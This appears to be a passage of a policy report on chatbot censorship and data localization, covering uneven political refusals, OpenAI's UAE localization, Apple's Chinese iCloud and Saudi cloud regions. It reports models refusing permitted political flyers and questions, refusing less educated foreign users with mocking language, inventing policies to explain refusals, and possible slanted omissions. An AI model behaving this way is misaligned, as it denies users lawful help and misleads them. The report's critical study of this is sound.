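The labels are also unreliable. With 700,000 replies, the researchers had to label them automatically, and their tools disagreed. A classifier they had built flagged soft moderation in 53.9% of replies, while two general-purpose models flagged about 16%. The classifier was more accurate on a sample that people checked, but it counted polite disagreement with an insult to gay people as soft moderation, and most users wouldn't call that a refusal. The tested models are also old by now, dating from 2024 and early 2025.

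Chen and Koudas (2026), in *Location, Location, Generation*, used a better method, but they measured which sources the models cited, not whether they refused. They asked ChatGPT and Gemini commercial questions, such as which robot vacuum is best, and sent each one twice to separate the effect of location from chance. Through its API, ChatGPT ignored the network address but followed a location that the application declared. Gemini did the reverse, and cited different sources in different countries even when the question had nothing to do with place. Google's search engine may be responsible for much of the change. Still, the results make it more plausible that a user's network address affects refusals by Gemini than by ChatGPT. They also suggest that a VPN might not help the journalist if the app on her phone declares her location.

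Language mattered more than location in the study by Lipphardt and colleagues. Prompts in Zulu were moderated 33.8% of the time, compared with 22.4% for prompts in Portuguese. Changing location with a VPN wouldn't solve this for someone who writes only in Zulu. The researchers suspect that the models were trained on too little Zulu to judge what was harmless.

Location had its largest effect on prompts sent from Iran and Cuba. DeepSeek was the only one of the eight online models that answered them at all.

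### Who the user says they are

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) tested whether a user's description of themselves changes how models respond. They put a short user biography before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, some about common misconceptions and some from science exams. They counted a response as a refusal if the model chose none of the answers. The paper appeared at the AI conference AAAI in January 2026, but the models tested (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3) date from 2024.

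Claude 3 Opus refused 10.9% of questions when the biography described a foreigner with little education, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. The rate was 3.77% for highly educated foreigners and 3.01% for less educated Americans, so refusals rose substantially only when the user was both foreign and less educated. GPT-4 hardly refused anyone. Llama 3 refused less educated foreigners slightly less often than users with no biography.

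This evidence suggests that the journalist would have risked little by mentioning that she was Egyptian, because she would presumably have come across as educated. A factory worker she was interviewing might have been treated worse. Claude 3 Opus refused questions about nuclear power, anatomy, weapons and the September 11 attacks for less educated users from Iran or Russia, but answered them for other users. Some refusals included a statement that it didn't want to mislead the user. The researchers found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of its refusals to less educated users.

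The biographies may make the effect look larger than it would be in ordinary use. GPT-4 wrote many of them, some from a prompt asking for a "very uneducated" person who spoke poor English, and few people introduce themselves that way. But a chatbot's memory could give the model the same impression of a user. The questions weren't political, so the study can't show whether a model would refuse to discuss a protest with an Iranian.

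Newer tests leave the same gap. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave more recent models 2,700 user profiles and found that the models shifted their political answers toward the user's stated ideology. The profiles varied ideology, race, gender, age and education, but left out country of origin. *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* (2026) did involve countries. The researchers told five models where the user was and found that the place turned up in answers to unrelated questions, but they didn't measure refusals.

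In the closest test, Lipphardt and colleagues added a location to the prompts for one model, Qwen 2.5, and saw no significant change in moderation. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison by country of origin on current models, although it would be cheap. A researcher could send requests from Cairo and Sydney for a flyer against Egypt's president, with and without a sentence saying where the user lives, and repeat each request 20 times.

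### Why the subject of a request matters

Of the three possibilities, the evidence is strongest that refusals vary with the country a request is about. The Oversight Board doesn't claim to know why, but its researchers mention possible causes such as bias in the training data, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour, and decisions by companies worried about legal risk.

Governments can influence models through training data. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues found that at least 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a large public training set shared long passages with state-coordinated media. The share was as high as 24% for documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions. They then trained a small open model, Llama 2, on 6,400 news articles scripted by the Chinese state. When they asked it about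 China in Chinese, its answers were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time.

Commercial models showed a similar lean. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions about China in Chinese and in English, and human judges found the Chinese answer more favourable to the government in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries with a largely exclusive language, models' answers in the local language were more favourable to the government where the press was less free. Messing, one of the researchers, has since rerun the main tests on current models and found the same pattern. The study left out Egypt because Arabic is spoken in too many countries, so it isn't clear how far the finding applies to the journalist.

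State media don't explain the Board's results well, though. The *Nature* study measured how favourable an answer was, and the effect was strongest in the state's own language. The Board asked its questions in English, where criticism of Xi Jinping is plentiful. A model that had simply absorbed propaganda should also have praised restrictive governments when asked for an opinion, and most of the models didn't.

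Journalism about repression is a more likely way for the training data to have caused these refusals. English-language newspapers have reported for years that Thai courts jail people for insulting the king. A model trained on those reports could come to associate jokes about him with crime and danger, and refuse them because of its general training to avoid both. This would fit the refusals that cited Thai law and the user's safety. It would also mean that reporting on censorship had helped to spread it. But nobody has tested this, and the reasons a model gives for a refusal aren't reliable evidence of the cause.

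Deliberate rules are the obvious explanation for some Chinese models. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains that China requires companies to restrict politically sensitive content. Lipphardt and colleagues found that DeepSeek's online service moderated statements about religion in China 41.4% of the time, compared with about 24% when they ran the downloadable version of the same model themselves. This suggests the company adds restrictions to its own service.

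A deliberate rule looks less likely for American models. If Google had decided to protect the king of Thailand, it would presumably have done so in all its models, yet Gemini 3 Pro refused most of the flyers against him and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote three of five flyers against Japan's prime minister and refused the other two. Rules usually produce more consistent behaviour. Suzor, a member of the Board who helped lead the study, thinks that inadequate checking by companies could explain many of the effects (*An Export We Don't Want*). Tang (2026) reports in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* that several companies did not immediately reply when the Associated Press asked about the findings.

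A uniform safeguard can also lead a model to refuse more for some countries. Many providers tell users not to break local laws. If a company trains its model to follow that rule everywhere, the model will help with a flyer against King Charles but refuse one against the Thai king, because only the second is illegal in the king's own country. The strictest governments would then get the most protection from criticism. A provider that wants uniform treatment therefore has to check its model's behavior as well as its policy.

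The Oversight Board asks companies to do this kind of checking from the selection of training data onwards, based on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. It also wants them to publish government requests that affect a model's answers, explain how they respond to demands that conflict with human rights law, and inform the businesses that build on their models. Publishing requests would expose political pressure but not restrictions that a model had picked up by accident, which testing is more useful for finding. The Board's experiment took at most 14,000 queries, which any large provider could afford to run before releasing a model.

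### When a warning protects the user better

Many of the refusals cited the user's own safety. The danger can be real, since a Thai court can impose up to 15 years in prison for a single insult to the king, but a refusal does little to reduce it. Someone in Bangkok who wants a flyer can write it herself or try another chatbot, and she will face the same law without having learned anything about it. The provider's log will still contain her request.

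A warning would usually serve her better. The model could explain what the law forbids and how severe the penalties are, suggest ways to make the flyer less risky, and then write it if she still wants it. She has information the model lacks, such as whether she has already left the country and how much danger she is willing to accept.

A warning also works better than a refusal when the provider doesn't know where the user is. The student in Brisbane loses almost nothing by reading that his flyer would be illegal in Thailand, and he may be glad of the reminder if he plans to visit his parents. If the model refuses, he doesn't get the flyer, and nobody in Thailand is any safer. Providers often can't tell where someone is, let alone which government threatens them, so this is a strong argument for giving everyone the same warning.

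The warning has to be specific to be useful. Llama 4 Maverick told one user that criticism in a sensitive political context "can be risky and potentially harmful", which the user would already have known. If a user asks whether to join a protest, the model should discuss the reasons for protesting separately from the chance of arrest. The Oversight Board also recommends telling users when a legal restriction or government pressure has influenced an answer, and naming the country responsible. The company should base that notice on its records of its own rules, because a model may invent a policy to explain its refusal.

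Warnings have a serious drawback for people with a hostile government. If the chatbot tells the journalist that her flyer is a crime and she asks for it anyway, the log becomes evidence that she knew it was illegal, which a prosecutor might find more useful than the flyer. A provider could reduce this risk by showing legal information outside the conversation and not recording who saw it, or by keeping no log at all.

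Refusal makes more sense when the danger falls on someone who hasn't agreed to it. If the journalist asks for a flyer that names a prisoner's sister as a witness to his torture, the sister could be arrested for something she never saw. The model might also be unable to advise reliably on a question where a mistake could be disastrous, such as whether a particular app will hide the journalist from the police. In either case, it can decline that part, explain why, and help with the rest.

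## OpenAI in the United Arab Emirates

OpenAI is deliberately adapting its products for the United Arab Emirates, whereas the uneven refusals that the Oversight Board found in American models look mostly accidental. OpenAI has published rules for how far its adaptations may go. The Emirates is a federation of seven monarchies that bans political parties and has imprisoned many of its critics, so some ChatGPT users there have good reason to fear their government.

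Ordinary users in the Emirates get the global version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI plans to adjust where Emirati law prohibits certain content. OpenAI has reportedly also been building a separate version for the Emirati government with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. It also lets businesses, universities and public bodies have their ChatGPT conversations stored and processed inside the country. OpenAI makes different promises about each of these arrangements.

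### The version for the government

In February 2026, OpenAI and G42 were working on a version of ChatGPT tuned to the Emirates' language, political outlook and speech restrictions, Albergotti (2026) reported in the Semafor article *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*. OpenAI officials told Albergotti that the government would use it. The companies hadn't settled the details, but they expected the chatbot to be fluent in the local Arabic dialect, and it might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the state hoped the chatbot would express political views consistent with the monarchy's.

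The claim about the political line comes from a single anonymous source, though one who had worked on the project. It describes what the customer wanted, and OpenAI may not have agreed to it. But OpenAI officials did confirm that a version for the government was in development.

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan chairs G42, OpenAI's commercial partner. He is also the president's brother, the government's national security adviser and the head of the country's biggest sovereign wealth fund. A request from G42 can therefore be hard to tell apart from a request from the state.

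OpenAI would fine-tune an existing model for the Emirates, giving it a comparatively small amount of extra training, because training a new one would cost too much. Fine-tuning can teach a model a dialect and can also change how it discusses a ruler. It is less predictable than a filter that blocks certain words, and determined users can often get around the restrictions it adds. Albergotti concludes that governments will find AI models much harder to control than social media. This is probably true for users who try to get around the restrictions, but a political slant mostly influences people who haven't noticed it.

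By early December 2026, neither company appeared to have announced the release of the tuned version, though they had announced much else. On November 2, Abu Dhabi organisations signed four agreements with OpenAI during a visit by its chief executive, Sam Altman. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026) carried the state news agency's account, which doesn't mention a ChatGPT with local political views. In the government project, OpenAI's models help officials check applications for permits and certificates against the rules, and officials make the final decisions. Abu Dhabi wants to become the first "AI-native" government, but Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) reports that the project so far consists of one pilot, on food imports.

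Under another agreement, more relevant to ordinary people, OpenAI and Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, will spend five years bringing AI to the country's government, businesses and schools. Inception42 was already planning to put AI agents into the federal government and automate half of its operations within two years, according to Circuit's *Abu Dhabi’s Inception42 installs AI agents across UAE government* (2026). If the tuned ChatGPT exists, Inception42 could easily distribute it to ministries and classrooms. But the companies may have dropped or delayed it, or officials may already be using it without an announcement.

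### What OpenAI allows localization to change

On the day of Semafor's report, OpenAI published *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), a policy on localization, its word for adapting a model to a country. The policy says that useful AI should speak local languages in local accents, respect local laws and reflect local values. The policy allows localization to change the language or tone of an answer, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, OpenAI promises to tell the user in the same response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. It also promises to label anything it adds.

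The policy draws on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) sets out "red-line principles", some of which cover every use of OpenAI's models and others only the products it offers directly to consumers.

| Promise | ChatGPT for consumers | Versions run by businesses, schools or governments |
|---|---|---|
| No use for persecution or mass surveillance | binding | binding |
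| No use for large-scale manipulation or for eroding civic participation | binding | binding |
| Protection of users' privacy | binding | binding |
| Easy access to safety-critical information | binding | encouraged |
| No localization that overrides the Spec's main rules | binding | encouraged |
| Openness about legal omissions and other important changes | binding | encouraged |

OpenAI encourages developers and the administrators of organisations' accounts to keep the last three promises, "though we do not require it". It explains that the promises may not make sense in every case, and that anyone can still get a transparent experience from the consumer product. To get that experience, an Emirati civil servant would have to suspect that the chatbot at work was leaving things out, then ask ChatGPT the same question on a personal account.

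A version that G42 runs for the government would presumably fall in the right-hand column. The only localized version that OpenAI names in its policy, a pilot for students in Estonia, seems to fall there too, because it is part of ChatGPT Edu, which schools and universities administer. So the promises that matter most for localization don't apply to the products that OpenAI has been localizing most.

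Even for consumers, the texts differ slightly. The October Model Spec forbids localization from overriding the main rules, except for "legal compliance". The February policy states this rule without the exception and mentions the law only in its promise to disclose omissions. If an Emirati law required a chatbot to describe the monarchy favourably, the Spec might allow OpenAI to obey it, but the policy would not. OpenAI should say which text governs, and preferably that it will obey laws requiring an omission but not laws requiring a slant.

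### How ChatGPT might answer a restricted question

In 2013 an Emirati court tried 94 people accused of plotting to seize power and convicted 69. Some of the defendants had signed a 2011 petition asking for an elected parliament. Human rights groups called the trial unfair. Emirati law makes it a crime to publish material online that damages the reputation of the state or its institutions, so a chatbot answer that repeated this criticism might be illegal. Suppose a student in Sharjah asks ChatGPT what the defendants did and whether their trial was fair.

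ChatGPT could give her the dates, the charges and the verdicts, then tell her that it has left out criticism of the court because Emirati law restricts it. OpenAI's policy requires this. She would then know that the criticism exists, and could look for it through a VPN or ask a cousin in London.

ChatGPT could instead reply that it can't discuss the subject. If OpenAI had added the restriction to comply with the law, this reply would break the company's promise, because the student wouldn't learn that the law was the reason. She might take the refusal for a technical fault or a general rule about politics. The Oversight Board's tests show that models also refuse political requests without any legal reason, so she couldn't infer much from the refusal itself.

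The most harmful answer would seem complete but omit the petition and the complaints about the trial. ChatGPT could truthfully tell her that a court convicted 69 people of plotting against the state, and that the government says it acted to protect the country's stability. From that alone, she would probably conclude that the defendants were dangerous men who deserved their punishment. The policy forbids this omission in the consumer product because it changes the balance of facts. It would allow ChatGPT to include the government's view as one among others, or to add a labeled official statement.

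A government version could give the slanted answer more easily. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats objectivity as a default that explicit instructions can override. OpenAI rules out using its own hidden instructions to compromise objectivity, but only in products such as ChatGPT. A ministry that built a chatbot on OpenAI's models could therefore instruct it to defend the court, and wouldn't have to tell users. The main limit is OpenAI's red line against large-scale manipulation. A chatbot that taught every pupil in the country the official version of the trial ought to cross that line, but OpenAI hasn't explained where it would draw the line.

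The promised notice is also hard to deliver if OpenAI has fine-tuned the model to avoid a subject. Software can attach a notice whenever a separate filter removes a passage, but a fine-tuned model may not produce a passage to remove, so nothing would trigger the notice. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training can have unintended effects. Outsiders could check by asking about the trial repeatedly from Abu Dhabi and London, in Arabic and English.

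A notice can also be vague. "Some political content is unavailable" would arguably satisfy the policy but tell the student much less than "criticism of the court is unavailable". In Albergotti's hypothetical example, a user asks about gay rights and ChatGPT replies that the request violates the law in that country. That wording could frighten people out of asking lawful questions. The notice should make clear that the law restricts the answer, unless asking is itself a crime.

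Notices could also endanger users through the records they create. To attach a notice, OpenAI's systems have to detect that the student's question touched a restricted subject. If they also log the detection, they create a list of people who asked about banned topics, which the Emirati government could demand. As with legal warnings, OpenAI could avoid this by not recording who saw the notice, or by counting notices only in total.

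### What data and inference residency move into the Emirates

Business customers have been able to keep stored ChatGPT data in the Emirates since November 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI added inference residency, which lets the model run on chips in the country too. The only other places with this option were the United States and Europe, according to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*. Customers who chose it could at first use only GPT-5.2, an older model, but they can now use the GPT-5.6 family.

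Only ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and some API customers can choose data residency in the Emirates, so it doesn't move a student's conversations on a personal account. But her university can choose the Emirates for its ChatGPT Edu workspace on her behalf, and whatever she types in that workspace then goes to servers in the country. Middle East AI News lists Khalifa University, UAE University and NYU Abu Dhabi among the users of data residency, along with G42 and the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala.

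Under data residency, OpenAI stores prompts, answers, uploaded files, saved memories and their backups in the chosen region. Logins, billing details, workspace settings, logs without content and some other data may be stored elsewhere, according to OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*. Even with inference residency, machines abroad may extract the text from a PDF or route a request. This division is close to the worst possible for someone who fears the Emirati government, because the text of her conversations, which American law protects most strongly, is within the state's physical reach, while the less revealing records may be in another country.

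It isn't clear who operates the machines. In 2025, EnterpriseAM reported a plan for G42 to build Stargate UAE, a huge data centre in Abu Dhabi, and for OpenAI and the American company Oracle to run it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents* that the state oil company ADNOC will run its OpenAI systems on computing infrastructure provided by G42. OpenAI's help page doesn't name an operator for inference residency in general, or state whether inference residency uses Stargate. If G42 staff have physical access to the machines, a security service could get into the building without asking OpenAI.

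Someone who got into the building might still be unable to read stored data, because OpenAI encrypts it. Some business customers can manage their own encryption keys, according to C# Corner's *OpenAI Expands Global Data Residency Options for Business Customers*. Otherwise OpenAI presumably controls the keys, though it doesn't say on its help page where it keeps them or who can use them. A bank that manages its own keys is better protected against someone who steals the disks, but if the customer is a ministry or a state university, the government holds the keys. Encrypting stored data also doesn't protect a conversation while the model is processing it, because the model needs the unencrypted text.

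The Emirati authorities may find it easiest to obtain users' conversations from OpenAI's institutional customers. A state university can't easily refuse an order from its own government, and an organisation's administrators can often retrieve what its members typed. The authorities could also order a local data-centre operator to hand over equipment, or order OpenAI to decrypt what is on it.

OpenAI's published policy would require it to test such an order against American law and human rights norms. That test works best when the data is abroad and officials need the company's cooperation. With servers and large contracts in the country, OpenAI has more to lose by refusing. It might also face an Emirati order to disclose content that American law forbids it to give to foreign governments. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said how it would resolve that conflict, whether G42 can reach customers'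 data, or whether it has received such an order.

A customer in Dubai who chooses local storage makes its data easier for the Emirati government to reach. American prosecutors can still obtain the data, because an American warrant can compel an American company to produce data that it controls abroad.

### The case for localization and the objections

OpenAI has strong reasons to stay in the Emirates and obey at least some of the country's laws. According to Arabian Business, about 60% of people aged 18 to 24 there used ChatGPT every week in late 2025, as did half of those aged 25 to 34. If OpenAI ignored local law, the government could block the service or prosecute the company's local staff. If the service were blocked, users would lose help with medical questions, job applications and homework, as well as an outside source on politics. The student in Sharjah is better off with an incomplete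 answer and an honest notice than with no ChatGPT.

Language is the least controversial part. A model that understands Gulf Arabic is more useful to people who don't write comfortably in English or formal Arabic, and it may be less likely to misread a harmless question and refuse it. Local processing has ordinary uses too. Hospitals and banks often must keep their records in the country, and tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live* notes that such requirements are spreading in the Emirates. Without inference residency, some of these organisations couldn't use OpenAI's models, or would have to choose a local competitor that made no promises about human rights.

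Most of the objections are to the political part. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* argues that even small changes to the cultural narratives in a model's output can have lasting effects. The article offers no measurements, but the concern is reasonable because so many young people use the product weekly. A newspaper reader knows roughly who controls the paper, but someone who asks a chatbot about a trial may think she is getting a neutral summary.

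The partnership also fits badly with OpenAI's reasons for working with governments. When OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries, the programme under which it now localizes models, it promised to spread "democratic AI", which it said would, for example, prevent governments from using AI to amass control. Stargate UAE was the programme's first partnership, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*. The Emirates can benefit from better hospitals and faster permits without being democratic, but a chatbot that follows the ruling family's political line would give the state more control over what people learn.

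Emirati investment makes it harder to trust OpenAI to refuse. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025 at a $500 billion valuation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reported that MGX also co-led a funding round for Anthropic in February 2026. A company may hesitate to offend an investor even if the investor makes no threats. Other governments may also ask for whatever the Emirates receives, and OpenAI would find it awkward to explain why one monarchy could have a loyal chatbot and another could not.

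The argument from access justifies much less than OpenAI's rules allow. It supports obeying some restrictions in the global ChatGPT, with a notice, because the government may otherwise block it. It does little to justify a slanted version for ministries or schools, since the government could have the dialect, the permit checks and the local servers without the slant. OpenAI could require any version that a government commissions for officials, pupils or the public to follow its rules on balance and notice. Officials could still limit such a chatbot to a topic like food imports, but couldn't instruct it to mislead people about a trial.

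## Apple's Chinese iCloud data and Google's Saudi cloud

OpenAI's servers in the Emirates are too new for anyone to know what happens to users once their government can reach their data. Apple has a longer record in China. iCloud backs up phones and stores photos, email, contacts and documents, so its data can reveal as much about someone as a chatbot's logs.

### How iCloud moved to Guizhou

In 2014, Apple began storing Chinese users' data in China on servers belonging to China Telecom, a state-owned carrier. Apple said the data was encrypted and the carrier couldn't read it (Fortune, 2014). At first, Apple kept the encryption keys abroad.

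China's Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in June 2017, ended that arrangement. The law and its accompanying cloud rules required foreign companies to store Chinese users' data in China and let a Chinese company run the service. Apple lobbied unsuccessfully to exempt iCloud. On February 28, 2018, it handed iCloud for mainland accounts to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data (GCBD), which Caixin Global's *Apple Hands Off China iCloud Data Operations* (2018) describes as a state-owned data management firm. The encryption keys moved to China too, according to MacRumors (2018). By July GCBD had moved the data to China Telecom, which was therefore storing it again, but now with the keys also in China.

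Apple sorted users by the country set in their account, so it didn't have to guess where they were. But someone who flees from Chengdu to Berlin and keeps her mainland account leaves her photos in Guizhou. If she changes the account's country, Apple's *iCloud operated by GCBD Terms and Conditions* require GCBD to transfer her files to Apple and then delete its own copy. Under the same terms, restrictions may apply to such a change. She also has to trust GCBD to delete its copy.

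### Where the data is, who has the keys and who runs the service

Suppose her phone had backed up pictures of a protest before she left. If the encrypted files are in Guizhou without their keys, police who seize the disks can destroy the pictures but can't see them. Apple has long relied on the same principle elsewhere, storing encrypted iCloud files with companies such as Amazon and Google without giving them the keys.

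Anyone who holds the encryption keys to cloud files can read them. In *Apple in China* (Cryptography Engineering, 2018), the cryptographer Matthew Green describes a test for who controls the keys. If you slip in a mud puddle, ruin your phone and forget your password, but Apple's support staff can still recover your files, you don't control the key. Most of iCloud failed this test. Writing before the handover, Green doubted that Chinese police would accept having to request every key from California, and he complained that Apple hadn't said where the keys would be stored.

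Moving the keys to Guizhou doesn't by itself give the police access to customers' pictures. Companies usually guard such keys in hardware security modules, which are built to make keys very difficult to copy. But the service has to use the keys whenever a customer restores a backup, so its operator can also use them to obey an order for customer data.

The operator's legal identity therefore determines which government's orders it must obey. Foreign police who want content from Apple's American data centres must satisfy American law, according to Apple's *Legal Process Guidelines*. For mainland accounts, Apple's Chinese-language guidelines instead give police an email address at GCBD, a Chinese company. Amnesty International warned in 2018 that GCBD would have few ways to refuse requests from the police or state security.

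A government can get one of these things without the others. Before 2018, for example, some of Chinese users' iCloud data was stored in China, but Apple ran the service and kept the encryption keys abroad.

### The New York Times investigation

In May 2021 The New York Times published an investigation into Apple's concessions in China. It found that Chinese state employees were handling the servers and that Apple had changed its user agreement to make GCBD the legal owner of Chinese customers' iCloud data (Hackett, 2021, *Apple's unholy compromises in China*). The Times called the arrangement "a legal shield from American law". The American ban on giving content directly to foreign governments doesn't bind GCBD.

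The Times also found that China wouldn't let Apple use its normal hardware security modules, made by the French company Thales. Apple built its own from an old version of the iPhone's software and cheap Apple TV hardware. The newspaper leaned towards the explanation that Chinese officials had found the Thales devices too hard to break into. Hackett adds that the officials may have thought the devices insecure or disliked foreign technology.

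Apple replied that it had "never compromised the security of our users or their data" and that its Chinese data centres had its most sophisticated protections. This addresses the worry about hackers better than the worry about GCBD, because the operator can still use a key when the police send an order, however well Apple guards it.

The Times found no evidence that the government had used the keys to access users' data, according to The Hacker News (2021). It did find that Apple had given the government the contents of iCloud accounts in nine cases since the law passed, and had challenged three requests.

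### The protection that mainland users can switch on

In theory, mainland users can avoid much of this danger. GCBD's terms, last revised in September 2026, offer Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that extends end-to-end encryption, in which only the user's devices have the keys. Apple's *iCloud data security overview* says the setting raises the number of protected categories from 15 to 25, adding phone backups, photos and notes. If the woman from Chengdu had switched it on, GCBD could have given the police her protest pictures only in encrypted form. Apple had by then withdrawn the same feature from users in Britain, after a government order.

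The setting is off by default, though, and it never covers email, contacts or calendars. Her address book could give the police the names of everyone she organised with. Some metadata also stays readable, including when she took a photo and which apps she had backed up. A shared folder keeps end-to-end encryption only if everyone in it has turned the setting on.

Apple encrypts messages end to end by default, but an ordinary iCloud backup includes a copy of the key. Many people who think their messages are private have therefore given the operator a way to read them.

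Apple's overview doesn't mention a weaker version for China, and no outside test of the Chinese version appears to be public. Chinese users also seem to lack Private Relay, which hides a person's network address from websites. The terms don't list it among the paid features for Chinese users.

### What Apple gives the Chinese police

Apple's transparency reports, unlike those of OpenAI and Anthropic, give figures for each country. These are the requests about customers' accounts for the second half of 2025:

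| Country | Requests | Challenged or rejected | Led to disclosure of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16,809 | 3,043 | 7,845 |
| Brazil | 3,952 | 310 | 1,942 |
| China (mainland) | 441 | 3 | 293 |
| Germany | 3,121 | 215 | 2 |
| Britain | 3,296 | 19 | 2 |
| India | 164 | 99 | 0 |
| Turkey | 51 | 24 | 0 |

China sends Apple few requests but usually gets content, which Germany and India almost never do. Treaty requests can't account for all of China's disclosures, because Apple identified only 124 such requests from all countries combined. At least 169 of the disclosures to China therefore took another route, most likely through GCBD, the local operator. Brazil must also have another route, which Apple doesn't explain, so a local operator may not be the only way to get content.

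Apple's disclosures of content to China have grown greatly. In the first half of 2019, China made 25 requests covering nearly 15,700 accounts, and only one led to the disclosure of content, according to TechNode (2020). In late 2025 its requests covered 2,461 accounts. Chinese police apparently used to ask who owned long lists of accounts and now ask for the contents of particular ones. A change in what Apple counts could also explain some of the rise in disclosures.

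Apple challenged fewer than 1% of China's requests, but also fewer than 1% of Britain's, so the low rate doesn't prove that Apple is especially compliant in China. The report also doesn't describe what the suspects had done, and most of the 293 cases may concern fraud or violence. The 2,461 accounts must be a tiny fraction of Apple's Chinese users.

More seriously, the report never mentions GCBD. Apple says its contracts require service providers to apply Apple's standard to government requests. It doesn't say whether its figures include every order GCBD answers, and they couldn't include access the security services obtained without an order.

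The Gulf states had far less success with Apple. In the same six months, the Emirates got no data from 43 requests of all kinds, and Saudi Arabia got none from its one request, which concerned a single device. They may have sent poor requests or may prefer spyware, but the contrast with China is what one would expect if a local operator made disclosure much easier.

### Google's data centres in Saudi Arabia

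In December 2020 Google announced an agreement with the Saudi state oil company, Aramco, to set up a cloud region, a group of data centres where businesses rent storage and computing power. The region was for business customers, so the plan didn't involve moving Saudis' Gmail accounts there. But a Saudi woman's records could end up there if her bank, her clinic or the company behind an app on her phone rented space.

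This is hard for users to follow, as the case of Snap, which makes Snapchat, shows. Google's announcement originally mentioned Snap. After the digital-rights groups Access Now and CIPPIC wrote to both firms in January 2021, Snap said that only cached "public content" passed through Google's cloud, and Google deleted the reference, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Access Now, CIPPIC flag serious human rights concerns with new Google Cloud*.

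Human Rights Watch (2021) asked Google how it would vet employees with access to the data and what it would do about a request that was legal under Saudi law but violated international human rights standards. The second question is the central one, because a company that has promised both to obey local law and to respect human rights has to break one promise when the two conflict.

Google replied that it had commissioned an independent human rights assessment and taken steps to address the problems it identified. Amnesty International's *Saudi Arabia* (2021) points out that Google didn't specify those steps. Google also doesn't appear to have published the assessment. Access Now called the plan dangerous, and in May 2021 human rights groups jointly asked Google to halt it. Google opened the cloud region in Dammam in November 2023.

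Google lets cloud customers keep their encryption keys outside its systems. This protects a Saudi company if someone pressures Google's staff, but it doesn't protect the company's users if officials order the company to decrypt their records.

The critics had good reason to worry about staff. Human Rights Watch and its allies noted that Saudi Arabia had already obtained citizens' data illegally from inside American technology companies. In 2019 American prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees with looking up critics' account details for Saudi officials, and a jury convicted one of them in 2022. That data was held outside Saudi Arabia, whereas a local data centre gives such a government more employees to threaten or recruit and a legal way to request data.

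Microsoft announced a Saudi cloud region in 2023. Human Rights Watch's *Saudi Arabia* objected that Saudi law lets state agencies access data for vaguely defined "security reasons". Amazon followed. In a statement carried by Scoop's *Bad For Human Rights And For Business*, Access Now said Amazon had given a "brief, inadequate, and dismissive response" to detailed questions. Because the three largest American cloud companies are all willing to build there, a refusal by one might keep little data out of the country. A shared rule, such as publishing the human rights assessment before construction starts, would be harder for Saudi Arabia to get around by switching suppliers.

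### Europe wants its data out of American reach

European governments often want local storage for the opposite reason, to protect their citizens from a foreign state. Their main worry is the CLOUD Act, an American law passed in March 2018. It confirmed that warrants served on companies under American jurisdiction also cover data they store abroad, though a company can challenge a warrant in court.

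On June 10, 2025, a French Senate inquiry questioned Anton Carniaux, legal director of Microsoft France, about data that Microsoft handles for UGAP, which buys services for French schools, town halls and other public bodies. The senators asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without French approval. "No, I cannot guarantee that," he replied under oath, according to it-daily's *Legal Director confirmed*. He added that it had never happened. Techzine's *As expected, Microsoft cannot guarantee data sovereignty in the EU* reports that Microsoft also says it would challenge an American demand for European data.

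Even if Microsoft kept every file in France, Carniaux would have to give the same answer, because an American company would still control them. Microsoft's "sovereign" cloud also puts European staff in charge of access and lets customers control encryption, according to BornCity's *Sovereign EU cloud debacle*. If a town hall holds the only keys, any stored files Microsoft handed over under an American warrant would be unreadable. But much cloud software, including chatbots, has to work on readable text, and the town hall would still depend on Microsoft's code.

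The fear of American access has some basis. In the second half of 2025, American intelligence orders sought content from at least 77,500 Apple accounts, about 30 times as many as Chinese police named in their account requests. Apple doesn't reveal how many belonged to Europeans, and these orders rest on a surveillance law rather than the CLOUD Act. Still, a French civil servant and a Chinese dissident face very different dangers, because the American government can read the civil servant's files but usually can't arrest him in France.

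The CLOUD Act also allows the agreements that let Britain and a few other allies send orders directly to American companies. Britain didn't need a data localization law to use its agreement, under which it sent Apple at least 2,000 warrants for content in the same six months. The table evidently leaves these warrants out, since it shows only two disclosures of content to Britain.

### What changes for the people involved

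If Egypt copied the Chinese law and OpenAI complied, the journalist in Cairo might see only a new set of terms to accept, and her phone would work as before. But an Egyptian operator could give the police her conversations without having to satisfy an American judge or OpenAI's human rights test. If OpenAI stored only encrypted records in Egypt and kept the keys and legal control abroad, she would lose much less protection.

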